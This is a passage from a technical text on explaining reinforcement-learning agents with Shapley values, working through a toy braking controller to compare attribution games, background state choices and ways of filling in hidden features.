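Anyone who finds one axiom unsuitable can drop it and keep the others. *Unifying Attribution-Based Explanations* describes two families of rules that result. Semivalues give equal weight to coalitions of equal size, but their attributions need not sum to the gap. Random-order values always sum to the gap but may weight some orders more heavily than others. The Shapley value is the only rule in both families.

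The best-known semivalue other than Shapley's is the Banzhaf value, which the American lawyer John Banzhaf proposed in the 1960s to measure voting power. It weights all coalitions of the other features equally:

$$\beta_i(v) = \frac{1}{2^{n-1}} \sum_{C \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \Big[ v(C \cup \{i\}) - v(C) \Big].$$

With two features, the Banzhaf value equals the Shapley value, so the original braking attributions do not change. With the duplicated closing-speed sensor, the Banzhaf value gives 2.3125 to closeness and 0.8125 to each sensor. These total 3.9375, which is 0.1875 more than the gap of 3.75 m/s². Rescaling the three numbers would correct the total but break linearity, because the scaling factor would vary from game to game. The Banzhaf value may be suitable for comparing features, but it cannot show how much of the gap came from each one.

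Frye, Rowat and Feige (2019), in *Asymmetric Shapley values*, give up symmetry instead. They object to sharing credit equally between two features when one is known to cause the other, since an analyst might prefer to credit the cause. Their rule replaces the equal weights on orders with a probability $w(O)$ for each order $O$:

$$\phi_i^{(w)}(v) = \sum_{O} w(O) \Big[ v\big(P_i(O) \cup \{i\}\big) - v\big(P_i(O)\big) \Big],$$

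where $P_i(O)$ is again the set of features ahead of $i$. Every choice of weights preserves efficiency, linearity and nullity. Allowing only orders in which causes come before their effects favours root causes, and reversing the restriction favours immediate ones. The analyst need not know the full causal structure, because orders that the known facts leave open can share the weight equally.

Frye and colleagues tested this on census data, with a neural network that predicts whether a person earns more than $50,000. They placed age, sex, native country and race ahead of the other eight features, such as education and marital status. Sex had a fairly small ordinary Shapley value but the largest asymmetric one, equivalent to about 3% of the model's accuracy. The two values differ because sex helps predict several of the later features, and revealing it first credits it with that information.

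For an agent, such an ordering makes sense when one reading derives from another or when the observation includes readings from several moments. Suppose the second closing-speed sensor copies the first, so the analyst always reveals the original before the copy. With equal weight on the three remaining orders, the original gets 1.5, the copy gets 0 and closeness gets 2.25. Kumar and colleagues expected this approach to give the other features the attributions they would have without the copy. Here it does not, since closeness had 2.125 in the game without the copy. To restore that figure, the weights would have to make closeness equally likely to come before or after the original sensor.

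Kumar and colleagues consider this dependence on prior knowledge a serious limitation. In the two-feature braking game, closeness gets 1.75 if it is revealed first and 2.5 if it is revealed last, so an analyst could choose the order that suits a preferred conclusion. Because the two features are independent in this game, there is no causal reason to prefer either order, and Frye and colleagues' method weights both equally, giving closeness its Shapley value of 2.125.

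## Deciding which output of the agent to explain

An analyst can use Shapley values to explain any of several quantities. For the braking controller, these include the command in m/s², the amount of braking applied (which may differ from the command), and whether the car stops in time. Many trained agents also compute an estimate of their future reward, which can be explained in the same way. Each quantity has its own gap between its actual and average values, and a feature that accounts for much of one gap may account for none of another.

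### Continuous actions

If an action can take any value in a range, the probability of each exact value is generally zero, so the continuous policy game uses the policy's mean action. A controller that always gives the same output in the same state also fits the game, since its output is its mean. Beechey and colleagues treat earlier applications of SHAP to such controllers as this special case, where the policy's bell curve has zero width.

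Beechey and colleagues justify the game's payoffs by proving that no other function of the known features predicts the full policy's mean action with a lower average squared error. For example, suppose an observer knows only that the car ahead is close, and in that case the controller brakes at 2 or 6 m/s² with equal probability. Guessing the average, 4, gives an average squared error of 4, while guessing 5 gives an average squared error of 5.

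The average action may be the best guess and still not resemble anything the agent does. Suppose a car avoids obstacles by steering 5° to the left in half of the states and 5° to the right in the other half. Its average action is to steer straight ahead, into the obstacle. The attributions still add up to the 5° difference between the car's action and the average, but nobody should take the average for an action the agent would choose.

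The same problem can arise within a single state if a policy draws its action from a distribution with two peaks, because the mean falls between them. The continuous policy game uses a bell curve of fixed width, which rules out both two peaks and a spread that varies with the state. If an agent's steering becomes more erratic in fog, the attributions of its mean action won't show the change, and the analyst would need another game with the spread as the payoff.

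When an action has several dimensions, each dimension gets its own game. Suppose the braking controller also steers 1° towards the shoulder whenever the gap is closing fast. Its average steering is 0.5°, and closing speed accounts for the whole 0.5° difference between that average and the steering in the explained state. Closeness contributes 2.125 m/s² to the braking and nothing to the steering. Adding these two contributions would be meaningless because one is in m/s² and the other is in degrees.

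When two action dimensions share a unit, linearity lets us combine their attributions. If a car has separate commands for drive and braking, its net acceleration is drive minus braking, so a feature's attribution for net acceleration is its drive attribution minus its braking attribution. The combined strength of a sideways and a forward push is not a weighted sum of the two, so linearity doesn't apply and it needs its own game.

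### Limits and angles

Real actuators have limits. Suppose the brakes cannot exceed 4 m/s². In the explained state, the controller commands 6 m/s², but the car brakes at only 4 m/s². The other three states are unaffected, but the average and the payoffs of the partial coalitions all change.

| | Commanded braking (m/s²) | Applied braking (m/s²) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing known | 2.25 | 1.75 |
| $a = 1$ known | 4 | 3 |
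| $b = 1$ known | 3.5 | 2.5 |
| Both known | 6 | 4 |
| Attribution of $a$ | 2.125 | 1.375 |
| Attribution of $b$ | 1.625 | 0.875 |

The limit lowers each feature's Shapley value by 0.75 m/s². It removes 2 m/s² of braking when both features equal 1 and nothing otherwise, so the applied braking is the command minus $2ab$. When both features equal 1, that term is 1.5 m/s² above its average, and this difference splits equally between the features because the term is symmetric in them. A tighter limit can completely hide the difference between the features. With a limit of 1 m/s², either feature alone brings the brakes to their limit, and each gets 0.125 m/s².

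The commanded braking is the better output to explain for an engineer who wants to know how the policy responds to its inputs, while the applied braking is better for an investigator who wants to know why the car slowed as it did. Anyone presenting an explanation needs to state which of the two it explains.

The analyst also has to apply the limit to each action before averaging. Averaging the commands first and then capping the payoffs at 4 gives 1.125 to $a$ and 0.625 to $b$. These add up to 1.75, which is the applied braking of 4 minus the average command of 2.25, so the result mixes applied and commanded braking. The same issue arises within a single state when the policy is random. If its commands are normally distributed with a mean at the limit of 4 and a standard deviation of 0.5, the brakes reduce half of the draws to 4, and the average applied braking is about 3.8.

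The average of several angles can be misleading because angles wrap around. A boat that steers 10° in half of the states and 350° in the other half always heads nearly north, but the average of the two numbers is 180°, due south, which makes the action gap at 10° equal to −170°. Writing the headings as +10° and −10° gives an average of 0° and a gap of 10°, which makes sense as long as the boat never turns near the point where the scale jumps. For a boat that may head anywhere, the analyst can explain the northward and eastward components of the heading as two separate dimensions. At 10° the northward component is 0.985, the same as its average, and the eastward component is 0.174, compared with an average of zero. However, the attributions are then for the components and can't be converted back into degrees.

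### Discrete actions

Many agents choose from a list of options, which software usually numbers. Beechey and colleagues (2023) pointed out that adding these numbers is meaningless. The average of two of them can also be a number that matches no action.

Renumbering an agent's actions can reverse the sign of the attributions even though its behavior stays the same. Suppose a version of the braking controller coasts when both features equal 0, brakes gently when exactly one equals 1, and brakes hard when both do. If these options are numbered 0, 1 and 2 in that order, the average label is 1. The label in the explained state, where both features equal 1, is 2, so each feature gets +0.5. If the numbers for gentle and hard braking are swapped, the average label becomes 1.25, the label in the explained state becomes 1, and each feature gets −0.125.

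The discrete policy game avoids the labels by explaining the probability of one option at a time. For an option $x$ and a coalition $C$, Beechey and colleagues define the payoff as

$$v_s^{x}(C) = \mathbb{E}\left[\,\pi(S, x) \mid S_C = s_C\,\right],$$

where $\pi(S, x)$ is the probability that the policy selects $x$ in state $S$. If the policy always makes the same choice in the same state, that probability is 0 or 1, and the payoff is the proportion of matching states in which the agent selects $x$. With no features known, it is how often the agent selects $x$ overall, which takes the place of the average action. The three-option controller gives these results when $a = b = 1$:

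| Option | Overall probability | Probability in this state | Attribution of $a$ | Attribution of $b$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coast | 0.25 | 0 | −0.125 | −0.125 |
| Brake gently | 0.5 | 0 | −0.25 | −0.25 |
| Brake hard | 0.25 | 1 | +0.375 | +0.375 |

Each attribution column adds up to zero because the probabilities always total 1, so a feature can make one option more likely only by making others less likely. Closeness and closing speed have equal attributions here, although closeness has the larger one when the output explained is braking in m/s². The three-option controller brakes gently when either feature alone equals 1, whereas the original brakes at 2 m/s² for closeness alone and 1 m/s² for closing speed alone.

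An analyst who looks only at the attributions for the chosen action can miss that a feature supports a wrong action just as much. Beechey and colleagues give the example of an agent that moves clockwise around four squares and observes each square's index and colour. In square 3, which is green, it moves north. The index, which identifies the square, adds 0.625 to the probability of north. The colour adds only 0.125, because another green square calls for a move west. For the same reason, the colour also adds 0.125 to the probability of west, the wrong move here, while the index reduces it by 0.375.

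Some numbered options are amounts of a single quantity, such as a torque that the designer has divided into steps. In that case, averaging makes sense and the analyst can use the continuous game, averaging the torques themselves rather than their positions in the list.

### Actions, outcomes and predictions

The return is the sum of the rewards an agent receives after it acts, often with later rewards discounted, and a value function estimates the expected return from each state. Besides the two policy games, which explain behaviour, Beechey and colleagues define one game for outcomes and one for predictions.

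In the outcome game, the payoff is the expected return when the agent has only the features in $C$ to act on in the explained state:

$$v_s^{\text{out}}(C) = \mathbb{E}_{\mu_C}\left[\,G \mid S = s\,\right].$$

Here $G$ is the return, and $\mu_C$ is a modified policy under which the agent uses the action probabilities from the discrete policy game whenever it is in state $s$. In all other states it follows its original policy with every feature visible, so any change in return comes from what the agent does in $s$. If hiding features gives some probability to an action that isn't available in $s$, the analyst removes that action and rescales the remaining probabilities to sum to 1.

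The prediction game leaves the agent's behaviour alone. It takes a value function $\hat{v}$ and averages its estimates over the states that match the known features:

$$v_s^{\text{pred}}(C) = \mathbb{E}\left[\,\hat{v}(S) \mid S_C = s_C\,\right].$$

The estimate may be the agent's own or an outside observer's. The game shows how each feature changes the expected success of an agent that will see all its features when it acts.

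The braking controller shows that attributions for an outcome can differ from attributions for the action. Beechey and colleagues suggest extending the outcome game to continuous actions by having the agent take the action given by the payoff of the continuous policy game. Suppose that in the explained state the car must brake at 3 m/s² or more to avoid a collision, which would reduce the reward by 10. With no features known, the controller would brake at 2.25 and crash. Knowing either feature alone would prevent the crash, since the braking would be 4 or 3.5, so each feature gets 5. If the car needed to brake at 3.8 m/s² instead, only closeness would bring the braking above the threshold, and it would get all 10. The braking attributions are 2.125 and 1.625 in both cases because the policy is the same.

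### The road-sign example

Beechey and colleagues work through the three games for a vehicle that follows road signs. Each sign shows a direction and a distance. At the first junction, the sign points right and reads 10 miles, a state they write as (R, 10). The vehicle turns right and reaches a second junction, (L, 2), where it turns left and reaches its destination. It makes half of its decisions at each junction. Every action gives a reward of −1, and reaching the destination adds 10, so the expected return is 8 from the first junction and 9 from the second. Turning left at the first junction leads to an equally short route, but turning right at the second takes the vehicle off the map and ends the trip.

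| State | Quantity explained | Nothing known | One feature known | Both known | Attribution of each feature |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (R, 10) | Probability of turning right | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | +0.25 |
| (R, 10) | Expected return | 8 | 8 | 8 | 0 |
| (R, 10) | Predicted return | 8.5 | 8 | 8 | −0.25 |
| (L, 2) | Probability of turning left | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | +0.25 |
| (L, 2) | Expected return | 4 | 9 | 9 | +2.5 |
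| (L, 2) | Predicted return | 8.5 | 9 | 9 | +0.25 |

Direction and distance tie throughout because, in the conditional game, either reading is enough to identify the junction.

At the first junction, the sign explains why the vehicle turns right but contributes nothing to its return, because a wrong turn there would not reduce the return. The sign also lowers the predicted return, since reading it reveals that the vehicle is still at the more distant junction. An analyst who looked only at the prediction might conclude that the sign harms the vehicle. At the second junction, the vehicle would turn the wrong way half of the time without the sign. A wrong turn there yields a return of −1 and a correct one yields 9, for an average of 4. The sign therefore adds 5 units, which are split equally between its two readings.

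At the second junction, the outcome game starts from 4, the return of an agent that acts there without seeing the sign, whereas the prediction game starts from 8.5, the average value of the two states. Because the outcome game does not start from an average over the agent's states, its attributions need not cancel across states. Here they average 1.25 for each feature, while the prediction attributions average zero, as behaviour attributions do.

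In their 2023 paper, Beechey and colleagues also defined a version of the outcome game that hides features in every state the agent visits. It suits questions such as whether road markings matter to a vehicle over a whole journey, while the local game suits questions about one junction.

### What a value function can miss

Several earlier studies applied SHAP to an agent's value function. The software runs as easily on a value function as on a policy, and the results look similar. Beechey and colleagues classify these studies as explanations of predictions and warn against reading them as explanations of behaviour.

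In a Tic-Tac-Toe example, the agent plays X perfectly against a perfect opponent, so every game ends in a draw, which has a reward of 0, while a loss has a reward of −1. In one state, the opponent has two squares in a line, and the agent will lose unless it takes the bottom-centre square. The value function equals zero in every state, so in the prediction game every coalition has a payoff of zero and all nine squares get attributions of zero, even though the opponent's two squares force the agent's move. In the outcome game, those two squares get the largest attributions, because an agent that could not see them might fail to block.

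Explaining the predicted return can also cause the opposite error, giving a nonzero Shapley value to a feature that doesn't affect the action. In a small grid from the 2023 paper, the best action in all four squares is to move north. The two squares nearer the goal have a value of 9 and the other two a value of 8, so the average is 8.5. In one of the farther squares, learning the vertical coordinate lowers the predicted return from 8.5 to 8, so that coordinate gets a Shapley value of −0.5, even though it affects neither the agent's action nor the return the agent receives.

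These cases are deliberately extreme, since one has a constant value function and the other a constant policy. Beechey and colleagues also examined Mastermind, in which the agent guesses a secret code of two letters, each A or B. After guessing AA, the agent learns that one letter is correct and in the right place. This clue narrows the code to AB or BA, so the clue gets a large positive attribution for both the agent's next guess and the agent's expected return. But the clue's attribution for the predicted return is strongly negative, because a clue of zero would have left only one possible code.

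In other tasks, attributions for the predicted return can closely match the agent's behaviour. In a dice game from the same paper, the agent may re-roll either of two dice and wins if they total at least 10 when the game ends. The best policy keeps fives and sixes. Across all states, a die had a negative attribution for the predicted return exactly when the agent re-rolled it. They match because the rules let the agent directly replace a feature that lowers its chance of winning, whereas an agent cannot replace a road sign.

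Behaviour attributions are also a limited guide to performance. In another grid from the 2023 paper, Beechey and colleagues found a square where the horizontal coordinate contributes more than the vertical one to the probability of the best move. The two contribute equally to the expected return, because the horizontal coordinate also makes the worst move more likely. Explaining an action relative to the average action therefore requires a behaviour game, while claiming that a feature helps the agent succeed requires the outcome game. The outcome game needs either a simulator or enough experience to estimate the return of the modified policy. The FastSVERL models of Beechey and Şimşek approximate all three games for discrete actions.

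### Contrasting the chosen action with a rejected one

Someone who asks why a car braked hard may want to know why it didn't brake gently. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning*, proposed counterfactual Shapley values for such questions. They were responding to the 2023 version of SVERL, before the three-part framework of 2025. In their view, that version attributed expected returns without showing why an agent preferred one action to another.

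They use the difference in value between two actions as the payoff:

$$v_s(C) = Q_C(s_C, x^*) - Q_C(s_C, x),$$

where $x^*$ is the chosen action, $x$ is a rejected one, and $Q_C$ is the expected return from taking an action and then following the policy, as learned by an agent that observes only the features in $C$. A second form of the payoff compares the values of the states to which the two actions lead. By linearity, a feature's attribution for the difference equals its attribution for $x^*$ minus its attribution for $x$.

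In one of their grids, moving right is always best. Using the second form, they find that in one corner the two coordinates contribute 3.2 and 7.8 to the value of the square on the right, and 3.2 and 5.8 to the value of the square where the agent ends up if it tries to move up. The difference is 0 for the first coordinate and 2 for the second, which is the one that a move to the right changes. The corner's three rejected moves are about equally bad, but the differences for moving down are −1.1 and 3.1, because that move leads to a different square. The reasons for preferring an action can therefore depend on the alternative, even when the size of the preference does not.

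Shi and colleagues also average the contrast over the alternatives, which gives −0.4 and 2.4 in the corner. Their formula averages over all the actions, including the chosen one, whose difference from itself is zero, but the figures they report match an average over only the three rejected moves.

Shi and colleagues tried the method on a pendulum that the agent must swing upright, after restricting the torque to 11 values from −2 to 2. The average contrasts for the best torque were 5.0 for the cosine of the angle, −0.76 for its sine and −1.15 for the angular velocity. They set aside the velocity's negative contribution because it is common to the other torques and so not distinctive. That reasoning is hard to follow, since the subtraction would cancel a contribution common to every torque, but it left −1.15 for the velocity.

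More seriously, they train a separate agent for each subset of features, which has the same drawbacks as retraining a predictive model for each subset. Beechey and colleagues add that an agent that sees too little may never settle on a policy, and that if it does, it has solved a different problem from the original agent's. The contrast is also a difference in expected return, so it explains why one action was worth more than another. This isn't the same as explaining why the agent acted as it did if the agent doesn't always take the action with the highest value.

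However, an analyst can obtain the contrast without retraining by subtracting the attributions of two actions in the discrete policy game, which all come from the original policy. For the agent on the green square, the index contributes 0.625 to north and −0.375 to west, a difference of 1. The colour contributes 0.125 to each, a difference of zero, so it does not favour north over west even though its attribution for north is positive.

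For a continuous action, subtracting a fixed alternative from every payoff doesn't change the attributions. For example, subtracting 4 doesn't help an analyst explain why the controller braked at 6 m/s² rather than 4. For a useful contrast, the analyst needs either a value function that rates both amounts of braking or a different set of states to average over.

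## Choosing the states that define the average action

The average action is the payoff of the empty coalition, so the choice of states to average over determines which comparison the attributions explain. The calculation also takes the values of hidden features from these background states. An analyst can record them while the agent runs, take them from its training data or lay them out on a grid. The background can also be a chosen subset of situations, or a single state.

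### One action against three backgrounds

The controller brakes at 6 m/s² when the car ahead is close and the gap is closing fast. The table shows explanations of that action against three backgrounds, in m/s².

| Background states | Average action | Action gap | Attribution of $a$ | Attribution of $b$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All four, equally often | 2.25 | 3.75 | 2.125 | 1.625 |
| Only the clear road, $a = b = 0$ | 0 | 6 | 3.5 | 2.5 |
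| Only the two with a close car, $a = 1$ | 4 | 2 | 0 | 2 |

The attributions explain why the controller brakes harder than usual if the average covers all four states, and why it brakes at all if the average covers only the clear road. In the second case, every hidden feature equals 0, so the payoff is 0 with nothing known, 2 with closeness known, 1 with closing speed known and 6 with both known. Closeness adds 2 if it comes first and 5 if it comes second, for an average of 3.5. Closing speed adds 1 if it comes first and 4 if it comes second, for an average of 2.5.

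The last row explains why the controller brakes harder than it usually does behind a close car. A feature gets zero if its value in every background state is the same as in the state being explained, so closeness gets zero here. The controller may still use the distance to decide how hard to brake. The last row is the most useful of the three for answering a passenger who complains about harsh braking in dense traffic, where the car ahead is nearly always close.

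### The contrastive reading

Merrick and Taly (2019), in *The Explanation Game*, argue that analysts should choose the background deliberately instead of treating it as a detail of the software. They draw on research in cognitive psychology, which holds that people explain a surprising outcome by contrasting it with normal ones. To explain why grading software gave a student's work a B+, for example, Merrick and Taly would compare it with the work that got an A−, the next grade up, rather than with all submitted work.

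Their main result shows that every background is a collection of such contrasts. Take a single reference state $r$, and let the payoff of a coalition $C$ be the policy's action when the features in $C$ have their explained values and the others have their values in $r$:

$$v_{s,r}(C) = \pi\big(s_C,\, r_{N \setminus C}\big).$$

The attributions for a whole background $B$ are then the average of the attributions for its individual states:

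$$\phi_i(v_{s,B}) = \mathbb{E}_{r \sim B}\big[\phi_i(v_{s,r})\big].$$

This follows from linearity, because each coalition's payoff against the whole background is the mean of its payoffs against the single states. The braking controller has four possible reference states:

| Reference state | Action there | Action gap | Attribution of $a$ | Attribution of $b$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $a = 0$, $b = 0$ | 0 | 6 | 3.5 | 2.5 |
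| $a = 1$, $b = 0$ | 2 | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| $a = 0$, $b = 1$ | 1 | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| $a = 1$, $b = 1$ | 6 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Mean | 2.25 | 3.75 | 2.125 | 1.625 |

The two rows with a close car average to 0 and 2, as before. The table also shows why the controller braked at 6 m/s² rather than 2. It brakes at 2 only when the car is close and the gap is not closing fast, so closing speed gets the whole difference of 4. The decomposition holds when hidden features are drawn from the background independently of the known ones, as in the marginal game. Merrick and Taly note that it does not apply to the conditional game.

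The mean can hide large differences between the comparisons. Merrick and Taly explained a model's prediction of 210 bicycle rentals in one hour. The hour of the day had an average attribution of only 3 rentals, which made it look unimportant. But it had the largest attribution of any feature in more than 60% of the individual comparisons. Its average was small because the positive and negative values largely cancelled. They recommend checking the spread before relying on the mean. They also suggest grouping reference states that give similar attributions and reporting each group separately.

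### States the agent visits

Beechey and colleagues average the agent's action over the steady-state distribution, so the average action matches the everyday meaning of "usual". To approximate this distribution, an analyst runs the policy and records the states it visits.

This makes the average depend on how often the agent visits each state. If the braking controller drove almost entirely on clear roads, its average action would be close to zero and the attributions would approach 3.5 and 2.5. Retraining can therefore change an explanation both because the new policy acts differently in a given state and because it visits different states. An analyst comparing two versions of a policy should use the same background for both.

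Recording new states may be expensive or unsafe, but many training algorithms already keep a replay buffer, a store of the agent's past experience. Beechey and colleagues suggest using this buffer to learn which states the agent visits. But earlier versions of the policy collected much of that experience, so it may not reflect the states the current policy visits.

Suppose early versions of the braking controller followed other cars too closely, so the car ahead is close in nine tenths of the buffer's states. The gap between the cars is closing fast in half of the states, independently of closeness. Averaged over these states, the present controller's action is 3.65 m/s² instead of 2.25. The difference between the explained action and the average shrinks to 2.35, of which closeness gets 0.425 and closing speed gets 1.925. Using the buffer reverses which feature gets the larger share, although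 the policy and the explained state have not changed. Averaging the stored actions would be a further mistake, because earlier policies chose them.

Beechey and Şimşek measured the effect of old data in a version of Mastermind with 53 states, which is small enough to calculate the correct payoffs. They trained a model to estimate the payoffs using states the final policy visits, the raw buffer, and the same buffer reweighted towards what the final policy would do. Reweighting reduced the error, but the states the final policy visits still gave the most accurate estimates. Reweighting cannot supply states that the buffer lacks, and they add that when states have many dimensions, a buffer covers the true distribution only sparsely.

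### Grids and single reference states

A uniform grid gives every combination of feature values the same weight, however often the agent meets it. In the braking example, the four states occur equally often, so the grid and the steady-state distribution are identical. A grid requires no driving record and can serve as a common background for several policies. It also prevents a feature from getting more credit just because its value is rare. Merrick and Taly give the example of a hiring model that recommends only men who are good at lifting. Nine tenths of the applicants are men, so against the applicant pool a successful candidate gets 0.05 for being male and 0.45 for lifting. Against a uniform background he gets 0.375 for each, which reflects the equal roles of the two conditions in the model.

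But a grid also includes states that hardly ever occur. Merrick and Taly found an extreme case in a model that predicts whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. More than 90% of the people in the data had no capital gains, including the person whose prediction they explained. Uniform sampling almost never produces a value of exactly zero, so nearly every reference had some gains. The average prediction rose from 0.24 to 0.82, and capital gains got an attribution of −0.79 instead of −0.03. Similarly, a grid may include states that an agent never met in training. The agent's actions in those states could be arbitrary, but they still count towards the average.

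With a single reference state, the policy runs only once for each coalition. The comparison is easy to state, and the "average" is an action the policy gives in that state. But the attribution to closeness ranges from 0 to 5 m/s² across the four reference states in the table above. *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026), an audit of Shapley methods, warns that tabular data rarely have a neutral reference point, and that the choice between zero, the mean and the median can fundamentally change the attributions.

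A value of zero may not be possible. *OperatorSHAP* (2026), which applies Shapley values to neural networks that model physical systems, advises using a mean for quantities such as density that cannot be zero. For a car, a distance of zero to the vehicle ahead would be a collision. But the action in the mean state is not generally the average action. Suppose a different controller brakes at *v*²/4 m/s², where *v* is the closing speed in m/s, and *v* is 0 or 4 equally often. Its average braking is 2 m/s², but at the average closing speed of 2 m/s it brakes at 1 m/s².

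*OperatorSHAP* compared a zero baseline with a mean baseline on two of its problems and found no meaningful difference in how faithful the explanations were to the model. Each explanation had its own reference calculation, so the test shows that the method works about equally well with both baselines, but not which comparison a user needs.

### Chosen subsets

Averaging over a subset of states limits the comparison to relevant situations without relying on a single state. Merrick and Taly explained why a lending model rejected a high-income applicant with a predicted default risk of 0.28. Compared with all applicants, whose average risk was 0.14, the applicant's credit score, income and debt-to-income ratio each had an attribution of 0.00. Compared with accepted applicants, whose average risk was 0.05, their attributions were 0.02, 0.02 and 0.03. The number of recently opened accounts had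 the largest attribution in both cases, but only the second comparison showed that the other three features also counted against the applicant.

They chose that subset based on the model's decision, and an analyst can do the same with an agent's action. For example, the braking controller brakes at 2 m/s² or less in three of its four states. The action gap relative to those states is 5 m/s², of which closeness accounts for 2.83 and closing speed for 2.17. These values explain why the controller braked hard instead of gently or not at all.

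Another option is to choose states that resemble the explained one. *Explaining Deep Learning-based Anomaly Detection in Energy Consumption Data* (2025) does this for unusual readings, using a weighted similarity measure so that the background reflects each reading's context. But if the states are too similar, there may be little difference to explain. When Merrick and Taly grouped the references for their income prediction, the largest group (55% of the references) resembled the explained person and gave attributions close to zero.

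Subsets can also help when the agent never takes its average action, like the car that steers 5° left or right around obstacles but never straight ahead. If the background for a left swerve contains only the states in which the car swerves right, the average is an action the car actually takes, and the difference from the average action is 10° instead of 5°.

In the road-sign example from Beechey and colleagues, the vehicle never chooses at random, but its average probability of turning right is 0.5, which is the proportion of decisions in which it turns right. The average steering action can't be interpreted as a proportion, so averaging over a subset of states is more useful for steering.

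Choosing a subset of states gives the analyst considerable freedom, however. To play down the role of distance in the braking decision, they could compare it only with states in which the car ahead was close, and distance would get an attribution of zero. The attributions would be correct for that comparison, but a reader could recognise the choice only if the explanation stated which states were used.

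### How many states to use

A background drawn at random from a larger set introduces sampling error. By treating each reference state as a separate comparison, Merrick and Taly obtain a 95% confidence interval with no additional Shapley calculations:

$$\bar{\phi}_i \pm \frac{1.96\,\sigma_i}{\sqrt{N}},$$

where $\bar{\phi}_i$ is feature $i$'s mean attribution over $N$ sampled reference states and $\sigma_i$ is the standard deviation of its attributions across them. In the bicycle example, 100 references gave the hour of the day an interval from −36 to 15 rentals, which does not even establish the sign. The full test set narrowed it to between 0.0 and 5.1.

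In the braking example, the attribution for closeness is 0.5 m/s² larger than the one for closing speed. The same formula gives a margin for this difference of about ±0.63 m/s² with 100 randomly drawn states and ±0.20 m/s² with 1,000, so the smaller sample could put the features in the wrong order. The formula assumes independent draws, but consecutive moments from one drive are usually very similar, so 100 of them contain less information than 100 moments from separate drives.

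The documentation for the SHAP software suggests using 100 background samples. Yuan, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *An empirical study of the effect of background data size*, tested that advice on a neural network that predicts deaths in intensive care. For each background size, they drew 100 random backgrounds and measured how much the attributions varied. Increasing the size from 100 to 1,000 samples reduced the variance from 153 to 11 for age and from 27 to 5 for heart rate. The feature rankings became more stable, but the order still changed between draws, especially among features of moderate importance.

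Yuan and colleagues recommend using the largest representative background that the analyst has time to run. Computing time grows in proportion to the number of background states, so a trial with 100 is enough to estimate how long a larger one would take. They tested only one dataset and one type of network, so their results don't establish how many states are enough for other models. Taking more states from an unsuitable source, such as the tailgating buffer, makes the estimate more precise but still gives the wrong average.

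In *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026) found that backgrounds of 100 samples can still produce conflicting explanations. In one case, a model refused a loan with high confidence, and two runs of the same software listed completely different features in the top three. Some of the variation may have come from the software's random choice of coalitions, which they could not fully control. Replacing the data with a few cluster centres made repeated runs more consistent, but the results could differ sharply from those for the full data. Hwang and colleagues explain that the cluster centres are a different background and so define different Shapley values, which means that consistency between runs does not show that the explanation answers the original question.

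An analyst should report the average action, where the background states came from, which version of the policy produced them, how many there were and how they were selected. Without the details about the background states, a reader who sees 2 m/s² attributed to closing speed and nothing to closeness cannot tell whether the controller ignores distance or whether every background state had a close car. Beechey and colleagues criticise the 2019 traffic-signal study by Rizzo, Vantini and Chawla for not specifying the distribution of background states, which they say probably led to misinterpretation.

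## Filling in the features that a coalition leaves out

The action gap is the difference between the action in the explained state and the average action, so it is the same however the analyst fills in hidden features. The filling-in rule affects only the payoffs of coalitions between the empty and full ones, and therefore each feature's share of the gap. It has made no difference in the braking example so far, because closeness and closing speed are independent. In most agents, the features depend on one another. For example, the joint angles of a robot arm determine where its hand is, and a car's speed is related to its distance from the car ahead. The marginal, conditional and causal games can then give different explanations of the same action.

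### Three definitions of the payoff

The marginal game keeps the known features at their explained values and takes the hidden ones from a background state, whether or not that state resembles the explained one:

$$v_s^{\text{marg}}(C) = \mathbb{E}\left[\,\pi(s_C, S_{N \setminus C})\,\right].$$

All the hidden features come from the same background state, so they keep their usual relations to each other and lose only their relations to the known features.

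The conditional game averages over the states that agree with the explained one on every known feature:

$$v_s^{\text{cond}}(C) = \mathbb{E}\left[\,\pi(S) \mid S_C = s_C\,\right].$$

The causal game treats the known features as if someone had set them:

$$v_s^{\text{caus}}(C) = \mathbb{E}\left[\,\pi(S) \mid do(S_C = s_C)\,\right].$$

The *do* notation comes from the computer scientist Judea Pearl, who used it to distinguish observing a value from imposing one. Imposing a value on a feature changes what the feature affects, but not what normally causes it. For example, a driver who sees a collision warning light come on learns that the gap is closing, but a mechanic who switches the light on by hand does not make the gap close.

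### The warning light

Suppose the braking controller also observes such a light. Feature $c$ equals 1 when the light is on, and closing speed switches it, so $c$ always equals $b$. Two policies use these readings differently:

- Policy A brakes at $2a + b + 3ab$ and ignores the light.
- Policy B brakes at $2a + c + 3ac$ and ignores the closing-speed reading.

Both brake identically in every state that occurs. The table gives their payoffs, in m/s², for the state where all three features equal 1.

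| Known features | Marginal, A | Marginal, B | Conditional, A or B | Causal, A | Causal, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 2.25 | 2.25 | 2.25 | 2.25 | 2.25 |
| $a$ | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| $b$ | 3.5 | 2.25 | 3.5 | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| $c$ | 2.25 | 3.5 | 3.5 | 2.25 | 3.5 |
| $a$, $b$ | 6 | 4 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| $a$, $c$ | 4 | 6 | 6 | 4 | 6 |
| $b$, $c$ | 3.5 | 3.5 | 3.5 | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| all | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |

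The row in which only the light is known shows how the games differ. In the marginal game, policy A's payoff stays at 2.25 because its formula doesn't include the light. In the conditional game, it rises to 3.5 because the light is on only in states where the gap is closing fast. In the causal game, it stays at 2.25 because switching the light on doesn't change the closing speed. Policy B responds to the light, so its payoff is 3.5 in all three games.

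In the marginal game, policy A's light never changes a payoff and gets zero. The other two features then have the same game as before, which gives 2.125 and 1.625. For policy B, the light and the closing speed change places. In the conditional game, the subset form of the Shapley formula gives

$$\phi_a = \tfrac13(1.75) + \tfrac16(2.5) + \tfrac16(2.5) + \tfrac13(2.5) = 2.25,$$

$$\phi_b = \tfrac13(1.25) + \tfrac16(2) + \tfrac16(0) + \tfrac13(0) = 0.75.$$

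The light also gets 0.75, the same as a second closing-speed sensor would get. The causal game has the same payoffs as the marginal game for policy A and the conditional game for policy B, so it gives the same attributions as those games.

| Game | Policy | Closeness ($a$) | Closing speed ($b$) | Light ($c$) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal | A | 2.125 | 1.625 | 0 |
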